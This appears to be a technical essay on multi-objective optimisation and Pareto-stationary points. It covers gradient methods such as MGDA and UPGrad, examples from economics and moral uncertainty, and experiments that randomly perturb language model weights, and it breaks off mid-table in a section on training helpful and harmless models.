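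One possible reason is that gradients at a point far from all the optima are not independent, because they all point towards roughly the same region. Suppose there are two objectives, each falling in value with distance from its optimum, and the search approaches the midpoint between the optima at right angles to the line joining them. When its distance from the midpoint is five times the gap between the optima, the gradients are only 11 degrees apart and 47% of directions improve both objectives. The share falls to 25% at a distance of half the gap and to 3% at a twentieth of it. The search therefore has a good chance of success at every step until it is close to the points where no direction improves every objective.

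The algorithm's goal also differs from that of someone who insists on unanimity. It is meant to bring a population near the set of Pareto-optimal points, and it can keep points that are incomparable with their predecessors. Brockhoff, Friedrich and colleagues (2007), in *Do additional objectives make a problem harder?*, show that adding an objective can speed up or slow down the search for Pareto-optimal points, depending on the objective. For example, if the original objective is flat over a large area, a new one that slopes in a useful direction can guide the search across it.

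### Random changes to a language model

Language models give a direct test of random steps in billions of dimensions. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to every parameter of trained Qwen2.5 language models, which ranged from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. They measured how many of 500 altered copies scored at least as well as the original on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and on Countdown, where the model must write an equation that reaches a target number from a given set of numbers.

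| Task | Smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) | Largest model (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown | 8% | 60% |

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 in each parameter, so these finite steps were about 22 units long in the smallest model and about 179 in the largest. If the distance to the optimum were the same for every model, Fisher's formula would predict a much lower chance of success in the larger models. Instead, success was more common in the larger models. One possible reason, which Gan and Isola draw from other research, is that only a few directions strongly affect performance on a task, so movement in the remaining billions of dimensions does little harm.

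Fisher's model can't explain a share above 50%. If a utility function is linear, exactly half of all steps improve it, because v improves it whenever −v worsens it. If it is concave, v and −v can't both improve it, so the share is at most half. A share of 64% therefore needs a landscape that curves upwards in places, which fits Gan and Isola's description of the larger models as lying in an accuracy "valley" with higher ground nearby. Part of the excess might instead come from ties, which the 64% includes, and from chance, because the models' output was partly random and an unlucky score for the original model would make the altered copies look better.

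The same random changes did not help every task equally. Gan and Isola ranked 500 altered copies on each of seven tasks, covering mathematics, programming, ordering the sentences of a story, and chemistry. They calculated "spectral discordance", which is 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings for different tasks. It is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are uncorrelated on average, and at most 7/6 for seven tasks. The discordance rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the altered copies are specialists, which gain on some tasks and lose on others.

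The rankings don't quite establish the losses, since they compare the altered copies with one another and not with the original model. When 60% of copies match or beat the original on a task, a copy in the lower half of the ranking may still be an improvement. Uncorrelated rankings also don't imply that a copy that does better on one task will tend to do worse on another. If the seven tasks were independent and 60% of copies improved on each one, 2.8% of copies would improve on all seven, compared with 0.8% if the share were 50%. Gan and Isola measured how closely the tasks' rankings agree, which doesn't give the share of copies that improve on every task.

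Two later papers suggest that many of the gains from the best copies are luck. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search for Countdown on OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model. The best single copy beat the original by 11 points on the 200 questions used to choose it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. On a set of 200 new questions, the selected copies averaged 69.7%, only slightly above the 69.4% average for randomly altered copies, while the original scored 67.7%.

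The second paper, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), tried 300 random changes to each of 18 models, kept the 20 best for each model and tested those on new questions. On GSM8K, at least one of the 20 still improved on the original for 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did.

Gan and Isola also built a method on these random changes, which picks the best 50 of 5,000 altered copies and has them vote on each answer. It often matched or beat standard training methods. On GSM8K with a three-billion-parameter model, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from fixing the format of answers the original model had already worked out, and 12.3 came from new correct answers. Dufour and colleagues reproduced the large gains from voting, but got similar ones without changing the model's parameters, by adding fixed random numbers to the scores it gives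 to possible next words. The voting method's success is therefore weak evidence about how many directions improve performance on a task.

Dufour and colleagues also found that the 50 selected changes were no closer together in direction than random ones, with an average cosine of 0.00006. They take this as evidence against a dense region of good models, but the test is too weak to tell. Even if accuracy were a linear function of the parameters, with a single gradient, the best 1% of random steps in seven billion dimensions would have an average cosine of only about one in a billion. Thousands of random steps can lie on the right side of a boundary even though each is almost at right angles to the gradient and they have nothing else in common.

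Gan and Isola reproduced the main pattern in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. They made 1,000 random changes to the network and tested how well each changed version continued a straight line. When the network had no previous training, small changes had little effect and no good solution lay nearby. When it had been trained on a mixture of curves, including lines, waves and steps, some changes made it much better at continuing the line. When it had been trained on straight lines alone, it was already almost perfect, and random changes did not improve it further.

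## Why do all common improving directions vanish at Pareto-optimal points?

A single smooth utility function has an improving direction wherever its gradient is non-zero, but several functions can have no common improving direction even when all their gradients are non-zero. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example with two losses. Written as utilities, they are −½x², which peaks at x = 0, and −½(x − 1)², which peaks at x = 1. At x = ½ their gradients are −½ and ½, so a small move in either direction raises one utility and lowers the other. The same trade-off holds everywhere between 0 and 1, and all of these points are Pareto-optimal.

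### The vanishing theorem

Suppose that x is weakly Pareto-optimal, that every u_i has a gradient g_i at x, and that x is an interior point, so short moves in every direction are available. Suppose, for contradiction, that some direction v has g_i·v > 0 for every i. The error in the first-order approximation shrinks faster than the step, so for each i there is a length t_i > 0 such that the step tv raises u_i whenever 0 < t < t_i. Any positive t smaller than all of the t_i therefore raises every u_i, which contradicts the weak Pareto-optimality of x. So no common improving direction exists at x, and by Gordan's alternative, there are non-negative weights that cancel the gradients.

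Every Pareto-optimal point is weakly Pareto-optimal, so the theorem applies to both kinds of point. The proof uses only points near x, so the theorem also holds at points that are optimal only among their neighbours.

The proof requires a finite number of candidates, because with infinitely many, the step lengths t_i can get arbitrarily close to zero. For example, let the candidates be x − nx² for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. At x = 0 every gradient is 1, so moving to the right raises every utility to first order. But a step of length t raises the nth utility only if t is less than 1/n, so no step raises them all, and x = 0 is Pareto-optimal even though it has a common improving direction.

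The point must also be in the interior of the feasible set. If two candidate utilities both increase with spending on every programme, a budget at the legal spending limit can be Pareto-optimal even though many directions would improve both utilities, because all of those directions would exceed the limit.

### Exchange rates implied by a point

The cancelling weights describe the trade-offs available at the point. With two candidates and positive weights, a small move that raises u_1 lowers u_2 by at least w_1/w_2 times as much, because the weighted rates of change add up to zero. In the one-dimensional example, the gradients at x = 0.25 are −0.25 and 0.75, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so moving left lowers u_2 by about three units for each unit it adds to u_1.

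Someone who stops at x = 0.25 acts as if one unit of u_1 were worth three units of u_2. At x = 0.5 she would act as if the units were worth the same, and at x = 0.75 as if one unit of u_2 were worth three units of u_1. She could move between these points without learning anything about which candidate is right, so the implied exchange rate reflects where she stopped and isn't evidence about value.

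The rate also depends on how we write the utilities. If we replaced −½(x − c)² with −|x − c|, each candidate would still rank all the points in the same order, and the Pareto-optimal points would still be those from 0 to 1. But at every point strictly between 0 and 1, the gradients would be −1 and 1, so the implied rate would be one for one.

Statisticians choose an exchange rate of this kind, λ, in ridge regression, which fits a formula to data by minimising the squared error plus λ times the squared size of the coefficients. *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems* (Hamada, Hayano and colleagues, 2019) treats the error and the size as two separate objectives. Each positive λ gives one Pareto-optimal fit, where slightly reducing the squared size increases the squared error by λ times as much. The two objectives don't determine λ, so users have to try various values and judge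 the results by some other standard.

### Stationary points that are not optimal

In *Global Analysis and Economics*, Smale (1975) calls the set of points with no common improving direction the "critical Pareto set". He treats it as the counterpart, for several functions, of the points where a single function's derivative is zero. Points of either kind can be maxima, minima or neither.

If the utilities are concave, every Pareto-stationary point x is weakly Pareto-optimal. The weighted sum w_1u_1 + … + w_ku_k is then also concave, and its gradient at x is zero, so x maximises the sum and no other point gives every utility a higher value.

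If the utilities are strictly concave, the point x is fully Pareto-optimal. If some other point y were at least as good as x for every candidate, strict concavity would make every utility higher at the midpoint between x and y than at x, so x would not even be weakly Pareto-optimal. Strictly positive weights also guarantee Pareto optimality for concave utilities, because any point better for one candidate and no worse for the rest would raise the weighted sum.

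Each row of the table gives a Pareto-stationary point that is not Pareto-optimal.

| Type | u_1 | u_2 | Stationary point | Missed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | x + y² | −x + y² | (0, 0) | Moving to (0, t) raises both by t² |
| Saddle | x + y² − z² | −x + y² − z² | (0, 0, 0) | Moving to (0, t, 0) raises both by t², while moving to (0, 0, t) lowers both by t² |
| Distant better point | x | x² − x | 0 | Moving to 2 raises both by 2 |
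| One candidate at its peak | −x² | −y² | (0, 1) | Moving to (0, 0) raises u_2 by 1 and leaves u_1 level |

In the first two rows, the gradients cancel when weighted equally. The average utility is y² in the first row, with a minimum at y = 0, and y² − z² in the second, with a saddle. A path of small improvements would stop at such a point only by chance, because almost any small displacement restores a common improving direction.

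Second derivatives can detect both problems. *Singular Continuation* (Lovison, 2010) restates Smale's test for points where only one set of weights cancels the gradients and all the weights are positive. At these points, any direction that raises one utility to first order lowers another, so we only need to check the directions in which every utility is level to first order. If the weighted sum of the utilities curves downwards in all those directions, the point is Pareto-optimal among its neighbours. In the first row, the only level direction is along y, and the average utility curves upwards in that direction.

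The third row passes this test. Any small move from 0 raises one utility and lowers the other, so 0 is locally Pareto-optimal. But both utilities are higher at every x above 1 than at 0. Reaching those points in small steps would require the second utility to fall by 0.25 before recovering, so someone who insists that every step improve both utilities would never start. Lovison notes that derivatives cannot distinguish these local optima from global ones. Distinguishing them requires global comparisons, which *An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives as its reason for aiming at stationarity when functions are not convex.

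The fourth row shows that concavity alone doesn't guarantee that a Pareto-stationary point is fully Pareto optimal. The first candidate utility is already at its maximum, which makes the point Pareto-stationary even if the second could still increase. Quinton and Rey therefore consider convergence to a stationary point a rather weak guarantee, even for convex losses.

Smale gives an example in which half of the stationary points are not Pareto-optimal. The available points form the surface of a sphere, and the two utilities are the two horizontal coordinates. The stationary points form two quarter-circles on opposite sides of the equator. On the first, both coordinates are positive or zero, and every point is Pareto-optimal. On the second, both are negative or zero, and wherever both are negative, a move towards either pole raises both utilities. Small steps that raise both utilities tend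 to lead from the second quarter-circle to the first.

### Ideal points

Suppose each candidate has an ideal point c_i, and utility falls with the squared distance from it:

u_i(x) = −½|x − c_i|².

The gradient is c_i − x, an arrow from the current point to the ideal point. A weighted average of the gradients is therefore

(w_1c_1 + … + w_kc_k) − x,

which is zero exactly when x is the same weighted average of the ideal points. The Pareto-stationary points thus form the convex hull of the ideal points, and because the utilities are strictly concave, all of them are Pareto-optimal. Outside the hull there is always a common improving direction, for example straight towards the nearest point of the hull. Sampaio shows that the stationarity gap γ equals the distance from x to the hull. Hamada and colleagues trace the same hull to a 1967 paper by Harold Kuhn on where to build a facility that serves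 several places. Any site outside the hull could move closer to all of them.

The improvement cone narrows steadily as x approaches the hull. Place two ideal points at −1 and +1 on an axis, and let x be at height h above their midpoint. The gradients are (−1, −h) and (1, −h), which are 2·arctan(1/h) apart. By the earlier formula for two candidates, the share of directions that improve both is

share = 1/2 − arctan(1/h)/π

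in any number of dimensions from two upwards. This formula gives the shares quoted earlier for a search with two objectives. For three candidates, let the ideal points be the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from its centre, with x at height h above the centre. The formula for three correlated normal variables then gives the last column.

| Height h, which is also γ | Share improving both of two candidates | Share improving all of three candidates |
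|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 46% |
| 1 | 25% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

Far from the hull of the ideal points, adding a third candidate hardly changes the share of directions that improve every utility. At a small distance h from the hull, that share is proportional to h for two candidates and to h² for three. With k ideal points, none of which lies in the flat space spanned by the others, it is proportional to h^(k−1) above the interior of the hull. Random changes are therefore much less likely to improve every utility close to the hull, and each added candidate makes the drop steeper.

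The hull result requires the candidates to agree on how much each coordinate matters. Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator*, derive the exact Pareto set when they do not. For example, suppose one candidate's ideal is (0, 0) and the other's is (1, 1). The first gives the second coordinate four times the weight of the first coordinate, and the other candidate does the reverse:

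u_1 = −½(x² + 4y²), u_2 = −½(4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²).

Halfway between the ideals, at (0.5, 0.5), both utilities are −0.625. At (0.8, 0.2) both are higher, at −0.4, because the point is farther from each candidate's ideal on the coordinate that candidate weights less. The Pareto set is a curve from one ideal to the other that passes through (0.8, 0.2) and meets the straight line between the ideals only at its ends.

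Auger and colleagues also show that if the available points form a closed convex set and all the coordinates matter equally, the Pareto set consists of the available points nearest to each point of the convex hull of the ideal points. For example, if the ideal points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and y must be at least 1, the Pareto set is the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, 1). Moving straight down from any point on this segment would raise both utilities but violate the constraint.

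### The dimension of the Pareto set

Given enough dimensions, the stationary points form a segment for two ideal points, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Counting unknowns and equations explains why. A stationary point has d coordinates, and its k weights add k − 1 unknowns because they must sum to 1. The weighted gradients must cancel in every coordinate, which gives d equations. With d + k − 1 unknowns and d equations, the set of stationary points typically has dimension k − 1 when k is at most d.

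Hamada and colleagues prove a precise version of this for strongly concave utilities, which curve downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Each set of weights then has exactly one point that maximises the weighted sum, and these points make up the whole Pareto set. If only one set of weights cancels the gradients at each Pareto-optimal point, the Pareto set is a smoothly bent version of the segment, triangle or tetrahedron. Each face is the Pareto set for a smaller group of candidates. In *Simpliciality of strongly convex problems*, Hamada and Ichiki (2019) extend the result to functions that are only once differentiable, although the shape may then have creases.

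Without the condition on the weights, the shape can be pinched. One of the examples by Hamada and colleagues has three candidates in three dimensions:

- u_1 = −x² − y² − z²
- u_2 = −x − y − x² − y² − z²
- u_3 = x + y − x² − 2y² − z²

At the origin the three gradients are (0, 0, 0), (−1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), so any weights with w_2 = w_3 cancel them. This whole line of weights leads to the same point, a pinch where the two patches of the Pareto set touch. The pinch therefore doesn't determine a single exchange rate between the utilities, even when their units are fixed. Adding a small multiple of z to u_1 removes the pinch. For strongly concave utilities, almost any small linear change removes such pinches if d is greater than 2k − 4 and at least k. Small linear changes also move the Pareto set only slightly, so small linear errors in the candidate utilities do little harm.

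*Hierarchical stratification of Pareto sets* (2014) finds that, for smooth functions in general, the Pareto set typically consists of pieces of dimension k − 1 with boundaries and corners. Exceptions exist, but arbitrarily small changes to the functions remove them. The pieces need not be connected.

A Pareto set of dimension k − 1 is thin when there are many more dimensions than candidates. With two candidates and 1,000 coordinates, it is typically a curve, and a randomly chosen point almost certainly has a common improving direction. When the number of candidates, k, exceeds the number of dimensions, d, the Pareto set can fill an open region. With three ideal points in a plane, it fills the triangle between them, and no small move from any point inside the triangle improves all three utilities. With a hundred ideal points evenly spaced around a circle, it fills 99.9% of the disc.

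Someone who starts outside such a region and moves continuously stops when she reaches its boundary. With the hundred ideal points, she stops on an edge or corner of the polygon. On an edge, only the two candidates at its ends have nonzero cancelling weights. Moving further in might raise all of the other 98, but it would lower at least one of these two.

### Incomplete preferences in an economy

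The Pareto-optimal set can thicken in the same way when people trade. If everyone has complete preferences of the standard kind (convex, with more of every good always better), the Pareto-optimal allocations among m people form a set of dimension m − 1, a result Smale credits to Truman Bewley. With two people and two goods, this set is a curve, which economists call the contract curve.

Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, considers people whose preferences depend on circumstances such as what they already own or when they choose. He treats a person in each circumstance as a separate version and applies the unanimity rule to these versions, so each one acts as a separate candidate utility function. He shows that the set of Pareto-optimal allocations can then have the same dimension as the set of all allocations, and that in some cases every allocation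 is Pareto-optimal.

Suppose one person values a unit of the first good at 1.4 units of the second, and another person values it at 2.2. Both gain if the person with the lower valuation sells the other a little of the first good, at 1.8 units of the second good for each unit. Such a trade is impossible only when the two valuations are exactly equal, so Pareto-optimal allocations are rare.

Now suppose the first person's valuation ranges from 1 to 2, depending on the version, and the other's from 1.5 to 3. All versions of the first person agree to sell only above 2, and all versions of the other agree to buy only below 1.5. In the opposite direction, the first person buys only below 1 and the other sells only above 3, so no price works either way. Slightly different holdings would shift these limits without making a trade possible, so all nearby allocations are Pareto-optimal too. The example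 has four candidates, two extreme versions of each person. It has only two dimensions because one person's holdings determine the other's.

Mandler's general theorem has the same structure. It assumes that some price vector lies strictly inside every person's range and that the ranges vary continuously with the allocation. The theorem implies that if the starting allocation is optimal and someone introduces a small amount of pollution, the allocation remains optimal, so the Pareto criterion provides no basis for a correction.

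Mandler's remedy is to add up utilities. A planner judges, for each group of goods, who gains most from an extra unit, but need not decide how any individual should weigh one group against another. If utilities are strictly concave and each group's utility depends only on the goods in that group, there is exactly one best allocation. Otherwise there may be several, but the set of best allocations has dimension at most the number of goods minus 1. Narrowing the choice this far requires comparisons between people, which unanimity was meant to avoid and which Mandler accepts are hard to make. Maximizing the sum can also lead to an allocation that is not Pareto-optimal, although he shows that this conflict disappears when individual preferences are incomplete enough.

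### Different paths from one start

When the Pareto set has more than one point, unanimous improvement usually doesn't determine where a person ends up. In the earlier example with ideal points (−1, 0) and (1, 0), both utilities are −1 at the starting point (0, 1). Moving straight down raises both until the path reaches (0, 0). A path could instead curve to the right, keeping its distance from (−1, 0) almost constant. Both utilities rise all the way, the first only slightly, and the path ends near (0.41, 0). Its mirror image ends near (−0.41, 0).

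| Path | End point | Gain in u_1 | Gain in u_2 | Implied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curving left | (−0.41, 0) | 0.83 | almost 0 | 0.71 and 0.29 |
| Straight down | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Curving right | (0.41, 0) | almost 0 | 0.83 | 0.29 and 0.71 |

Every step of all three paths increases both candidate utility functions, but the two functions are highest at different end points. The implied exchange rate on the left makes one unit of u_1 worth about 2.4 units of u_2, while the rate on the right makes one unit of u_2 worth about 2.4 units of u_1. Neither rate follows from the candidate functions.

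The order in which options are offered can have the same effect. Suppose the person starts at (0, 1) and is offered only two moves, one to (−0.4, 0) and one to (0.4, 0). Either move raises both utilities, so she accepts whichever comes first. She then refuses the other, because it would lower one utility from −0.18 to −0.98. Anyone who controls the order of the offers can therefore give nearly all of the gain to one candidate utility without proposing a move that lowers the other.

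How much the path matters depends on how much there is to gain. From height h above the midpoint, a point (s, 0) on the segment is better than the start for both candidates only if

|s| < √(1 + h²) − 1,

and some unanimous path leads to every such point. At h = 0.1, the possible end points lie within 0.005 of the midpoint. Once h exceeds √3, or about 1.73, they include the whole segment, so unanimous steps can lead all the way to either candidate's ideal point. The starting point matters as well. From (0.9, 0.1), close to the second candidate's ideal, every unanimous path that reaches the segment ends between 0.86 and 0.90.

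Hu and colleagues prove that a method approaches Pareto stationarity, given suitable step sizes, if each step follows a weighted average of the gradients that conflicts with none of them. Many methods meet this condition and can finish at different points, so proofs of convergence do not settle the choice either.

When utilities are not concave, the path can also determine whether the end point is Pareto-optimal. Smale describes two people trading two goods, one of whom has non-convex preferences. The end points that small trades can reach from a single start may then form two separate pieces. Some locally optimal allocations are worse than distant ones, but no sequence of small, mutually beneficial trades leads from them to those better allocations.

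## How is a common improving direction computed, and which one is chosen?

A non-empty improvement cone contains infinitely many directions, and where a series of unanimous improvements ends depends on which one is chosen at each step. Three kinds of method choose a direction by solving an optimisation problem at the current point. All three can find a common improving direction when one exists, but they often choose different ones.

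### A linear program

One method looks for the move with the highest guaranteed rate inside a box:

maximise β, subject to g_i·v ≥ β for every i and −1 ≤ v_j ≤ 1 for every coordinate j.

Della Santa (2024), in *A New Linear Programming Approach and a New Backtracking Strategy*, credits this program to Fliege and Svaiter (2000). Without the box, β could grow without limit, because doubling v doubles β. A common improving direction exists exactly when the largest β is positive. In the two-gradient example, with g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), the solution is v = (0.5, 1) with β = 0.5.

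If no common improving direction exists, the largest β is zero. The zero vector is then a solution, but there may be others. For the gradients (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), every v = (0, y) with y between 0 and 1 is a solution, so the program may return the zero vector even though the third utility could rise without lowering the others. Della Santa's version adds the sum of all the rates to the quantity being maximised. At a Pareto-stationary point, it returns a direction that raises some utilities and lowers none to first order, if there is one.

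The program has d + 1 unknowns. That is manageable for a tax reform with nine groups of goods, but for a neural network with a billion parameters, the program would have about a billion unknowns.

### The shortest weighted average

MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, moves along p, the nearest point from the proof of Gordan's alternative. It finds p by solving for the weights:

minimise |w_1g_1 + … + w_kg_k|, subject to w_i ≥ 0 and w_1 + … + w_k = 1.

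Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, proved that the algorithm converges to a Pareto-stationary point. Hu and colleagues also credit the method to Mukai (1980) and to Fliege and Svaiter, and give an equivalent problem that looks for the direction itself:

maximise min_i g_i·v − ½|v|².

The two problems have the same answer because the best guaranteed rate for a vector of length t is tγ, where γ is the stationarity gap. The expression tγ − ½t² is largest at t = γ, which is the length of p.

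For two gradients there is a formula for the first weight,

w_1 = (|g_2|² − g_1·g_2) / |g_1 − g_2|²,

rounded to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. In the example, w_1 is 1.6/3.2, or one half, so MGDA returns the midpoint found earlier, (0.2, 0.4).

When no common improving direction exists, MGDA returns the zero vector and stops. It does so even for the gradients (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), where the third utility could still rise.

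MGDA computes the dot product of every pair of gradients, which takes about k²d multiplications. It then solves for only k weights, however large d is. For large models, storing k full gradients can be harder than finding the weights.

### Projection onto the dual cone

Someone may already have a preferred direction q, such as the gradient of a favourite candidate. She can then look for the closest vector to q that lowers no candidate to first order:

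minimise |v − q|, subject to g_i·v ≥ 0 for every i.

The solution is q plus a sum of the gradients with non-negative weights, so this problem also has only k unknowns once the dot products have been computed. But if q lies outside the dual cone, its projection lies on the boundary, where at least one utility stays level.

Quinton and Rey's method, UPGrad, solves this problem by projecting each gradient separately and averaging the results. Let v_i be the projection of g_i. Then g_i·v_i = |v_i|², and no other candidate has a negative slope along v_i. The projection is zero only if −g_i lies in the gradient cone, which can't happen when a common improving direction exists. Each candidate therefore rises along its own projection and doesn't fall along any other, so all the candidates rise along the average.

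When no common improving direction exists, UPGrad still raises every candidate that can rise without lowering another. For the gradients (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the first two projections are zero and the average of all three is (0, 1/3). UPGrad stops only when a weighted sum of the gradients, with strictly positive weights, is zero, which is the condition in Stiemke's theorem. Each step solves k projection problems, all using the same table of dot products.

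PCGrad needs less computation. It corrects each gradient in a single pass, removing its conflicts with the others one at a time. With two candidates this gives the same result as UPGrad, but with three or more, removing one conflict can bring back another. Hu and colleagues give the example of the gradients (1, √3, 0.1), (−2, 0, 0.1) and (1, −√3, 0.1). Increasing the third coordinate would raise all three utilities, but PCGrad returns a direction that lowers the first.

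### The effect of changing units

In the two-gradient example, all three methods give the direction (1, 2), along which both utilities rise at the same rate. Multiplying u_2 by ten changes its gradient to (−6, 8). The improvement cone stays the same, but the methods no longer all give the same direction.

| Method | Answer before | Answer after | Rate of u_1 : rate of u_2 afterwards, in the original units |
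|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | (0.5, 1) | (1, y), for any y from 0.875 to 1 | between 10 : 1 and 5 : 1 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.57, 0.50) | 10 : 1 |
| UPGrad | (0.32, 0.64) | (0.32, 4.24) | 1 : 10 |

MGDA's direction increases every candidate utility that has a positive weight at the same rate. If u_2 is rescaled so that ten new units equal one old unit, equal rates in the new units mean that u_2, measured in its old units, rises a tenth as fast as u_1. The same rescaling shifts UPGrad's direction toward u_2, because a longer gradient contributes more to its average.

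Changing the units can move MGDA's direction anywhere inside the cone. As the factor on u_2 grows, the direction approaches (4, 3), the edge where u_2 stays constant, and as the factor shrinks towards zero, it approaches (0, 1), the edge where u_1 stays constant.

Choosing among the directions that improve every utility function requires a common scale, or a convention that replaces it, even though identifying those directions does not. If someone torn between two moral theories uses MGDA to decide which of the changes favored by both to make, she is in effect assuming an exchange rate between the theories.

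### Conventions that replace a common scale

One simple convention is to divide every gradient by its length before applying MGDA. Multiplying a utility by ten then has no effect. Yoon, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Chebyshev Center-Based Direction Selection for Multi-Objective Optimization and Training PINNs*, reach the same rule from geometry. They choose the unit vector that lies as far as possible from the nearest boundary of the dual cone:

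maximise r, subject to g_i·v/|g_i| ≥ r for every i and |v| ≤ 1.

The largest r is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the cone when centred at distance 1 from the origin, and the chosen direction points from the origin to the ball's centre. If the largest r is zero, the point is Pareto-stationary. In the two-gradient example, the chosen direction bisects the 53-degree wedge, and the ball's radius is 0.447.

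Other rules also don't depend on the units of the utilities, but they give different directions. One scales each gradient to length one and requires every utility to rise at the same rate. Another, from Nash's theory of bargaining, maximises the product of the rates. Yoon and colleagues compare the equal-rate rule with their own, using gradients in the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1). The table adds the bargaining rule and gives rates for unit gradients and steps of unit length.

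| Rule | Rate for u_1 | Rate for u_2 | Rate for u_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Chebyshev centre | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.943 |
| Largest product | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.975 |

Requiring equal rates is worse for all three candidates here than either alternative. The choice between the other two rules depends on whether a gain of 0.032 for the third candidate outweighs a loss of 0.005 for each of the others.

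The rules also differ in how they treat duplicates. Adding a second copy of u_1 doesn't change the convex hull, so it has no effect on MGDA or the Chebyshev rule. But it pulls UPGrad and the bargaining rule towards u_1. With these two rules, listing several versions of one moral theory gives that theory more influence.

Scaling gradients to length one treats each candidate's steepest rise at the current point as equally valuable. A candidate utility that barely changes in any direction then counts as much as one that changes a great deal. The result also depends on the units of the coordinates. If the second coordinate in the two-gradient example were measured in units ten times as large, the Chebyshev rule would choose the physical direction (1, 10.8) instead of (1, 2), and u_2 would rise about eight times as fast as u_1.

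Yoon and colleagues tested their Chebyshev rule on neural networks that learn to solve differential equations. These networks have separate losses for the equation and its boundary or starting conditions, often on very different scales. Over three runs on each of five problems, the rule had the lowest average error on four. MGDA without rescaling had between 2 and 105 times as much error. Rescaling clearly helped here, but the methods could be judged against a known correct solution, which someone unsure which utility function is right doesn't have.

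### Rates of convergence

Any method whose steps follow a weighted average of the gradients inside the dual cone approaches Pareto stationarity, and Hu and colleagues also prove how fast. Let S be the sum of the utilities. Suppose that S cannot exceed some value S_max and that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. If v = w_1g_1 + … + w_kg_k is in the dual cone, no g_i·v is negative, and no weight exceeds 1, so

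(g_1 + … + g_k)·v ≥ w_1(g_1·v) + … + w_k(g_k·v) = |v|².

Even after allowing for curvature, a step of v/L raises S by at least |v|²/(2L). The total rise cannot exceed S_max − S_0, where S_0 is the starting value. Since v is a weighted average of the gradients, |v| is at least γ. After T steps, therefore,

smallest γ so far ≤ √(2L(S_max − S_0)/T).

Reducing this bound tenfold takes 100 times as many steps. The result covers MGDA and, after rescaling, UPGrad. Following the gradient of S alone may lower some of the utilities, but it has a guarantee of the same order, so requiring a direction that improves every utility does not improve the order of the rate.

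Sampaio proves a matching lower bound. For any deterministic method that uses only values and gradients, and any number of steps T, there are smooth utilities, not necessarily concave, for which γ is at least

c√(LΔ/(T + 1))

at every point the method visits. Here c is a fixed positive constant, L limits how fast each gradient changes, and Δ limits how much the first utility can still rise. No such method can therefore guarantee a faster rate than 1/√T on all problems of this kind.

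The proof starts from a single function h(x) that is hard to climb. It adds separate coordinates y, in which the candidates have different ideal points a_i:

u_i = h(x) − (L/2)|y − a_i|².

The gap γ is then at least as large as the gradient of h, so a known lower bound for one function also holds for several functions. All the candidates agree about the coordinates x that make the problem hard, so the slow rate does not come from conflict between them.

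For concave utilities, γ can shrink in proportion to 1/T. Sampaio obtains this rate with an accelerated method that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the utilities, but this method does not prevent individual candidate utilities from falling.

Methods with the same theoretical rate can still produce different results. Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict income, with one objective for accuracy and two for fairness between groups. Projecting the average gradient onto the dual cone gave 79.0% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for MGDA, and did better on both fairness measures.

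### Errors in the gradients

In practice the gradients are often estimates. If each estimate is within a distance ε of the true gradient, the rates along a unit direction v are off by at most ε, as noted earlier, so v is safe if

estimated g_i·v > ε for every i.

This condition can't be weakened, because if an estimated rate is ε or less, the true gradient could be the estimate minus εv, and that candidate utility would then not increase along v. MGDA's direction meets the condition whenever any direction does, because it has the highest guaranteed rate.

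If some gradients are less certain than others, we can divide each one by its maximum error before applying MGDA. In the two-gradient example, suppose the error is at most 0.1 for g_1 and 0.5 for g_2. The direction (1, 2) raises both utilities at an estimated rate of 0.447, but u_2 could still fall because the error in its rate may be as large as 0.5. Dividing by the errors gives (10, 0) and (−1.2, 1.6), whose shortest weighted average is (0.2, 1.4). Along the direction (1, 7), u_1 rises at an estimated rate of 0.14 and u_2 at 0.71, and each rate is 1.41 times its maximum error. The direction doesn't depend on the units of the utilities, because changing the units rescales a gradient and its error by the same factor. Someone who mainly wants to avoid lowering any candidate utility by mistake therefore has a reason to scale the gradients this way.

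The test is very strict in high dimensions. If each of a million coordinates has an independent error of about 0.001, the whole gradient is off by about 1. But the typical error in the rate along a direction fixed in advance is only 0.001, so it helps to choose the direction with one set of data and check the rates with another. Reusing the first set would make the rates look too good, because the chosen direction partly follows the errors in that set.

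### Helpful and harmless language models

Developers often want a language model to be both helpful and harmless, but these aims can conflict. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate scoring model for each aim and trains the language model by reinforcement learning to score well on both. GAPO divides each gradient by its length raised to a power, then applies MGDA. A power of 1 gives the Chebyshev rule. With a power of 2, objectives with longer gradients rise faster, and in the example with u_2 multiplied by ten, GAPO chooses the same direction as UPGrad.

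Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and safety. These are the average scores on its test questions:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
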